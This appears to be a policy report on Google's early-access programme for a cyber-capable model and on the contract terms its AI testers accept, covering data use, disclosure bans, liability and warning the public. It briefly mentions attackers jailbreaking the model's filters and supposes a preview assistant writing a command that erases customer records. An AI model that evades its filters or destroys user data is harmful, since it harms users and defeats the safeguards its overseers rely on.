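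The lead is most useful to companies that write and run their own software. A large cloud provider can find a flaw, test a patch overnight and install it on all its computers within days. A hospital usually has to wait for its software supplier to provide a patch, and may then have to find a time when it can safely switch a system off. If the supplier needs eight days to produce and test the patch, and the hospital installs updates once a month, the 13 days will often end before the patch is installed.

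Patches can temporarily help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the supplier repaired, then look for organisations that have not installed the update. AI models make this comparison faster. A burst of patches during the restricted phase could increase the danger for organisations outside the programme that are slow to update, although leaving the flaws in place would only postpone that danger.

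Critics could also argue that attackers do not need to wait for Argon. It tied for first place on CWE-bench, a test of repairing vulnerabilities, so at least one other model was as good at that task. According to TechRepublic, Google had also documented an attack in May 2026 in which someone used AI to help exploit a previously unknown flaw. If criminals can already do this with other tools, holding Argon back for two weeks delays them very little.

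The hospital flaw is the strongest evidence against that argument. If earlier frontier models missed it, attackers using them probably did too, and the supplier had a chance to repair it before Argon became widely available. The head start is valuable for flaws that only the newest model can find. Nobody outside Google can say how many such flaws there are, because one example is not enough to estimate a rate.

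Some partners also had more than 13 days to prepare. An organisation that joined on 2 September had Google's cyber tools for 41 days before Argon's wider release and 69 days before Carbon's. It could use Flash Cyber to fix the easier flaws and practise checking and installing patches, which would leave its staff free to work on the harder flaws when Argon arrived. An organisation that joined in October had much less time for this.

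The filters may give defenders a longer advantage than early access does. From 13 October, attackers could pay for Argon, but only with filters, while Fairwind partners had a version that would answer their security questions in full. Defenders keep that advantage as long as the filters work. If someone finds a reliable jailbreak on the first day, attackers get almost the same model, and the defenders' lead is only the 13 days before 13 October.

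Two weeks seems useful for large technology companies but too short for many of the hospitals and utilities that Google says it wants to protect. A longer delay would help them, but it would also keep a useful model from everyone else, including small organisations outside Fairwind that want to check their own code. Google could make the choice easier to judge by publishing how many serious flaws its partners found in each phase, what share they had repaired by the wider release, and how long the rest took to repair.

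## The terms that testers accept

Google's published rules for Fairwind partners mostly cover who may use its models and for what purpose. Its published contracts for other testers also cover what Google may do with their data, what they may tell other people, and who pays if a product causes a loss. These contracts let Google learn a great deal from testers while owing them very little. The contracts for businesses don't make clear whether a tester who finds a dangerous fault may warn the public.

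### Which documents apply to whom

Individuals usually accept an agreement for one program. A business that tests AI on Google Cloud accepts several documents at once:

- Its main contract with Google, which contains the general duty of confidentiality.
- The Pre-GA Offerings Terms, a section of Google's *Service Specific Terms* (2025) that covers any cloud product offered before general availability.
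- A shorter set of preview terms for generative AI, Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2023), which the company has since revised many times.
- The terms of any tester program it joins. Google (2024) published such terms for Gemini for Google Cloud, a set of AI assistants for its cloud customers.

If these documents conflict, the tester program's terms take priority on the matters they cover. Google also has a Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, with different rules on data and liability, for customers who apply to test particular products.

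The tester and preview terms do not mention Bard, Project Astra or the Fairwind Program. Bard's testers may have had a contract with the outside supplier that provided the testing. Fairwind partners apply through their Google Cloud account team, so they probably accept at least the main contract.

### What individuals agree to

People who apply to the Google Labs program tell Google where they live, their age group, gender, languages, education, occupation and industry. They also answer questions about how they spend their time, which software they use every week and why they use generative AI. Google could use these answers to choose testers from a wide range of backgrounds, as it said it wanted to do for Bard. Applicants let Google and its affiliates use their answers and identifying information to improve current and future products. They can ask Google by email to delete the answers.

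Applicants also agree to "provide honest and constructive feedback on the experiment" and to follow the Google Labs Trusted Testers Program Agreement. The form does not include the text of that agreement, so it doesn't show whether applicants may discuss an experiment publicly or who will own their suggestions.

The duty to be constructive could discourage some useful feedback, even though Google is unlikely to sue anyone for breaching it. A tester who thinks an experiment is worthless may wonder whether advising Google to cancel it counts as constructive. The employee who called Bard "worse than useless" gave the company a clearer warning than a list of suggested improvements would have.

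Google asks for more information when it wants experienced users. In June 2026 it invited applications to a tester program for the Gemini app. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, applicants gave their name, region, age and profession, and described how often they used AI and their experience with competitors such as ChatGPT and Claude. Google said it was looking for "power users" but did not say how many it would accept. In its *Accessibility Trusted Tester Program Sign Up*, Google asks only for a name and an email address, and promises further details later.

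Google Fiber's *Trusted Tester Agreement* shows how strict a contract for individuals can be, though it does not bind people who test Google's AI, because Google Fiber is a sister company that tests broadband products. Its testers must keep even the existence of the program secret and transfer all rights in their feedback to the company. Each side's liability is normally limited to $100, but there is no limit if a tester breaks the confidentiality rules.

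Google Fiber tells customers that they may be able to share their experiences after the non-disclosure period ends. But the agreement's confidentiality section still applies after the agreement ends, with no end date, so a careful tester would wait for the company's permission. Google has a separate non-disclosure agreement for its Google Trial program and reminds those testers on its *Contacting Us* page to keep testing information private.

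### What Google may do with business testers' data

The March 2024 tester terms for Gemini for Google Cloud centre on Opt-in Data. This means the prompts a customer sends, and the output it receives, in a project that uses the unreleased products. A customer that joins gives Google a worldwide licence, without payment, to use, copy and modify this data for three purposes:

- Making sure that results are relevant and of high quality.
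- Diagnosing problems and checking the model's performance.
- Improving and developing the tested products and any other Google Cloud Platform service.

Google must aggregate, de-identify or pseudonymise the data before using it for product development. Aggregating means combining data from many users, for instance to find that a tenth of all prompts concern databases. De-identifying usually means removing whatever shows where the data came from. Pseudonymising replaces names with codes, so anyone who has the key can still work out whose data it is. The terms do not define these words, which matters because a prompt can identify a firm without naming it, for example by describing a product that only one company makes.

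Google owns any improvement that results from its use of the de-identified data. If a bank's prompts help Google correct the assistant's mistakes with a certain kind of database, Google can sell the corrected assistant to the bank's competitors. The bank keeps its rights in its own data under the main contract (the reseller Carahsoft hosts a version), which also lets Google use customers' suggestions "without restriction and without obligation". Google could hardly run a test on other terms, because it would have to negotiate with a tester before fixing each bug.

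Google tells customers not to use the tested products with sensitive confidential information, personal data or regulated data. This protects customers but makes the tests less realistic. A software company's code is usually confidential, and so are the documents that an office assistant would summarise. A firm that follows the rule strictly has to test on less important material and may miss faults that appear only in its real work. The customer also guarantees that it has every right and consent Google needs to use the data. If an employee pastes in a client's code without permission, the customer is responsible.

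The Pre-General Availability Program Agreement is more permissive, allowing Google to use a customer's test data, including personal data, to develop the test products and any other Google products the customer uses with them. The agreement's confidentiality rules still apply, as does Google's data processing addendum if the customer has accepted it. Government customers may use only test or experimental data unless Google authorises more. Hospitals and others covered by American health privacy law need Google's written consent before using patients' health information.

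Opting out is easier than getting the data deleted. Under the March 2024 tester terms, Google starts to delete a customer's Opt-in Data when it receives an opt-out request, but the terms set no deadline for finishing, and Google may keep and use de-identified data forever. The opt-out form, Google's *Trusted Tester Program*, refers to a version of the terms with numbered sections, which the March 2024 terms do not have. The form only withdraws permission for further use. To get the data deleted as well, a customer must email its Google contact. A careful customer would do both, whichever version of the terms it had accepted.

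Under the Pre-General Availability Program Agreement, Google deletes a customer's test data only when the whole cloud contract ends. A firm that leaves a test after a month but remains a Google customer for 10 years could have its test data on Google's systems for all that time. In Workspace Labs, which offers members of the public early AI features for Google's office software, Google may keep copies of users' data for up to four years if human reviewers have read or annotated them.

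### How the preview terms changed

Google's preview terms for generative AI apply to cloud customers whether or not they have joined a tester program. The company has narrowed the permitted uses of most previews but has exempted a growing list of products.

| Version | Permitted use | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2023 | No production use or disclosure of outputs; three other bans | |
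| April 2024 | No production use or disclosure of outputs | Rules for answers that draw on Google Search |
| July 2025 | Same | Rules for answers that draw on Google Maps |
| September 2025 | Same | Maps rules removed |
| November 2025 | Evaluation and testing only; same two bans | Co-Scientist clauses added |
| April 2026 | Same | 12 models exempt |
| By September 2026 | Same | 15 models and Co-Scientist exempt |
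| By late November 2026 | Same | 17 models and Co-Scientist exempt |

In Google's preview terms of May 2023, customers needed written permission to do any of the following:

- Use a preview for commercial or production purposes.
- Disclose its output to a third party.
- Submit personal data about people under 18, or data from websites aimed at children.
- Use the output to develop competing models, or try to extract or reverse engineer the product.
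- Make automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights without appropriate human supervision.

Google's preview terms of April 2024 kept only the bans on production use and disclosure, as did the September 2025 version. Google probably moved the other three bans into its general service terms. According to Google's published change log, the company added sections headed "Use Restrictions for AI/ML Services" and "Generative AI Services" to those terms on 5 June 2023, 25 days after the May version. It added a "Training Restriction" in August. The April 2024 preview terms then applied the general rules on generative AI to previews too.

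The log lists only headings, so it does not show whether the wording of each ban changed. But moving the bans would make sense, because children's data and unsupervised decisions are no less risky once a product is generally available. A ban on production use, by contrast, only makes sense for an unfinished product.

The ban on disclosing outputs has a larger effect on outside scrutiny. In February 2024 Simon Willison, one of the developers in the Gemini 1.5 Pro preview, published a list of his books that the model had produced. A business testing the same model on Google Cloud would probably have needed written permission to publish such a list, because the preview terms from before and after that date both include the ban. Google can give this permission in its documentation, so some customers may have had it without asking.

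On 18 November 2025, Google added to the terms that customers could use previews only for evaluation and testing. A university that used a preview for routine office work might previously have argued that this was neither commercial nor production use, but under the new rule it would have struggled to describe the work as a test. Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview the same day, so the stricter rule initially seemed to cover its newest model, unless Google had permitted other uses elsewhere.

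Google then removed these limits for its most important previews. In the April 2026 version, it exempted 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers used them through the API of its Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. By September it had exempted 15 models, including ones for robotics and weather forecasting, and extended the exemption from the API to the whole platform. The late November list also included AlphaGenome 2 and Gemini 3.5 Live Translate.

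No Gemini 4 model was on the list, but businesses may still have been able to use Argon or Carbon commercially. A generally available model needs no exemption, and Google can permit commercial use of a preview in its documentation or in an order form.

Because of the exemptions, a business can't tell from the word "preview" whether it may sell a product built on a model or only test the model, and it has to check a list. The exemptions lift only the extra limits in the preview terms, so the weaker protections in the Pre-GA Offerings Terms still apply to exempt models.

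### Permission to publish research done with Co-Scientist

The November 2025 version also had a section on Co-Scientist, Google's group of research agents. A customer could publish work "based on or in connection with" its use of Co-Scientist only if Google agreed in writing, which could be by email. The customer also had to cite Google's original paper, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and could not use Google's name or branding to endorse its work without permission.

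Scientists normally cite the tools they use, and Google had good reason to stop a laboratory from presenting an untested hypothesis as one it supported. The permission rule is harder to defend because its wording was broad enough to cover a study that tested whether Co-Scientist's ideas were any good. If 20 laboratories ran such studies and Google approved only the 10 most favourable, readers would get far too good an impression of the product. There is no evidence that Google refused anyone, but scientists might have avoided critical studies if they thought Google could refuse permission.

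Both clauses were still in the April 2026 version. By September Google had removed them, classed Co-Scientist as a paid preview, and exempted it from the bans on commercial use and disclosure. Under these terms, customers could then publish results without asking Google. Customers may still need permission to use Google's branding, because the main contract has its own section on publicity.

Customers must still check and meaningfully adapt Co-Scientist's suggestions before using them, and the product is still not intended for clinical use or research on human subjects. Google also kept a ban on plagiarism and other academic dishonesty. It dropped a ban on breaking the laws on human subjects, animal welfare and biosafety, but those laws apply regardless of the contract.

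### Who pays when a preview fails

Under the Pre-GA Offerings Terms, customers get previews "as is", with no warranty. Google may change, suspend or discontinue a preview at any time without notice. Its liability is normally capped at $25,000, or at the limit in the customer's main contract if that is lower. The cap has the usual exceptions, such as fraud and death or injury caused by negligence. A firm that lost $400,000 in sales because a preview failed would bear at least $375,000 of the loss, and might well recover nothing, because Google never promised that the preview would work.

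Previews also lack Google's indemnity, a promise to protect customers against certain legal claims by others. In November 2024, Google's list of generative AI services with additional indemnity protection included models such as Gemini and Imagen on the Vertex AI API, but only their generally available versions (Google, 2024). A company that used a preview to make an advertising image could therefore have had to defend a copyright claim without Google's protection.

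The Pre-General Availability Program Agreement is harsher for most customers. Outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, Google accepts no liability for damages, and a dissatisfied customer's only remedy is to stop testing. Customers in those countries keep the liability limits in their main contract. Customers everywhere must also, as far as the law permits, cover Google's costs if their use of a test product leads to a claim against Google.

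These terms are reasonable for a short experiment with harmless data, since a tester can avoid most losses by not relying on the product. They are much less suitable for the exempt models, which businesses may use to serve their own customers. A small company could build its main product on such a preview, and Google could suddenly discontinue it. The company could reduce the risk by keeping a generally available model ready as a replacement.

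In May 2026 Google clarified that when a finished service includes a preview component, its commitments for that service still apply if they are unrelated to the component. This helps customers who use a finished product with one preview feature, but not those who build directly on a preview.

### A firm that wants to publish, ship and leave

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software joined the Gemini for Google Cloud tester program in May 2024. For three months, its staff used an unreleased assistant that answers questions and writes code. The firm now wants to publish its test results, release a feature that uses the assistant, and withdraw its data. It has also found a fault that it thinks others should know about.

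| Aim | Allowed without asking | Needs Google's written permission | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results | Discuss them within the firm | Publish the assistant's answers | Whether the firm may publish scores alone |
| Ship a feature | Build and test it internally | Release it to customers | Whether the firm may sell software containing code the assistant wrote |
| Withdraw data | Opt out and request deletion | Make Google delete de-identified data | How long deletion will take |
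| Warn the public | Report the fault to Google | Quote the answers that show it | Whether the firm may describe the fault in its own words |

Suppose the assistant answered 355 of the firm's 500 test questions correctly, a score of 71%. The firm calculated that score itself, so the ban on disclosing the assistant's outputs does not obviously cover it. But the general service terms also address benchmarking. In June 2023, they required customers to get Google's written consent before publishing benchmark results (Google, 2023). By December 2025, Google had dropped that requirement, and customers could publish results if they included everything needed to repeat the test and let Google benchmark their public products in return.

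Google changed the benchmarking clause in August 2023 and again in December 2025, so neither of these versions necessarily applied in 2024. The firm would have to check the version in its own contract. The clause covers tests of the "Services", and under Google's terms previews are not Services. It probably applies anyway, since Google generally extends the rules for Services to previews, but asking for consent would be safest.

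Even with consent to publish the score, the firm would need permission to quote the assistant's answers. Without it, the firm could publish its 500 questions and marking rules, but readers could not see which answers it had marked wrong. Most readers also could not repeat the test, since they would not have the assistant, so a published score would be hard to check until Google released the product.

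Under the ban on production use, the firm can build the new feature and let its own staff try it, but it cannot release the feature until it has written permission or the preview becomes generally available. It is harder to say how the terms apply to code the assistant wrote. If a programmer accepted 20 lines from the assistant and the firm sells software containing them, the firm has arguably used a preview commercially and disclosed its output to every buyer. A strict reading would forbid this and make a coding assistant nearly useless to a software company. Google may not have intended that, but the firm should get an answer in writing before it sells the code.

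To withdraw its data, the firm can submit the opt-out form and email its Google contact to ask for deletion. It cannot insist that Google delete de-identified data or undo improvements already made with it. If Google had used the firm's prompts to train a model, deleting the stored prompts would not remove what the model had learned. The tester terms are also unclear about whether a customer that opts out of sharing data may keep using the assistant.

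If the firm had connected the assistant to Google Search through Vertex AI, it would also need to ask whether its opt-out covers Google's separate copies of the prompts and results from that feature. The April 2024 preview terms allow Google to store and use these in accordance with its privacy policy.

### Warning the public about a fault

Suppose the assistant, when asked to tidy a database, sometimes writes a command that erases customers' records. The firm can report this to Google at once, but it cannot publish the command without permission, because the command is the assistant's output. The terms are unclear on whether the firm may post a warning that describes the problem without quoting any output.

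The Pre-GA Offerings Terms have no confidentiality clause of their own, so whether the firm may disclose a fault it found depends mostly on the main contract, which requires each party to protect confidential information it receives from the other. Because the firm found the fault itself, it could argue that it is disclosing its own knowledge. Google could reply that it gave the firm confidential access to an unreleased product, and that the firm must also keep the product's behavior confidential. The firm's argument seems stronger if Google has announced the preview publicly, and weaker if the test itself is secret. In either case, the firm should not repeat what Google told it privately, such as the date of a planned fix.

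The Pre-General Availability Program Agreement leaves unclear whether testers may publish their own feedback. It classes customers' test data and feedback as confidential. This probably means that Google must protect them, since the duty of confidentiality normally falls on the recipient, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a tester not to publish its feedback.

Neither the tester terms nor the preview terms contain an exception for safety warnings or a date after which testers may publish. Project Zero, Google's own team of vulnerability researchers, has a well-known rule that sets such a date. It normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

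The firm also has a practical reason to stay silent. Either side may end the use of a preview at any time by written notice, so Google could remove a tester that embarrassed it without proving a breach of contract. There is no evidence that Google has done this to a business tester. But a firm that depends on early access may not want to risk losing it, especially if its competitors have access too.

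Even when a contract forbids disclosure, the law may protect a tester who reports a problem to a regulator. This protection varies between countries and may be weaker for a public post. Public bodies may also have to disclose test records, because the Pre-General Availability Program Agreement makes its confidentiality rules subject to the US Freedom of Information Act and similar laws. A journalist could therefore request a city government's records of a test and might learn about a fault that a private company would have kept confidential.

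Google has good reasons for some secrecy. Publicly describing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and a tester may mistake a problem in its own systems for a fault in the model. A fixed waiting period would address both concerns. Google could let testers publish a safety fault, with the outputs needed to demonstrate it, 90 days after reporting it or when the product becomes generally available, whichever comes first. Google would have time to make repairs, and the public would learn about any serious fault that remained when the product became generally available.
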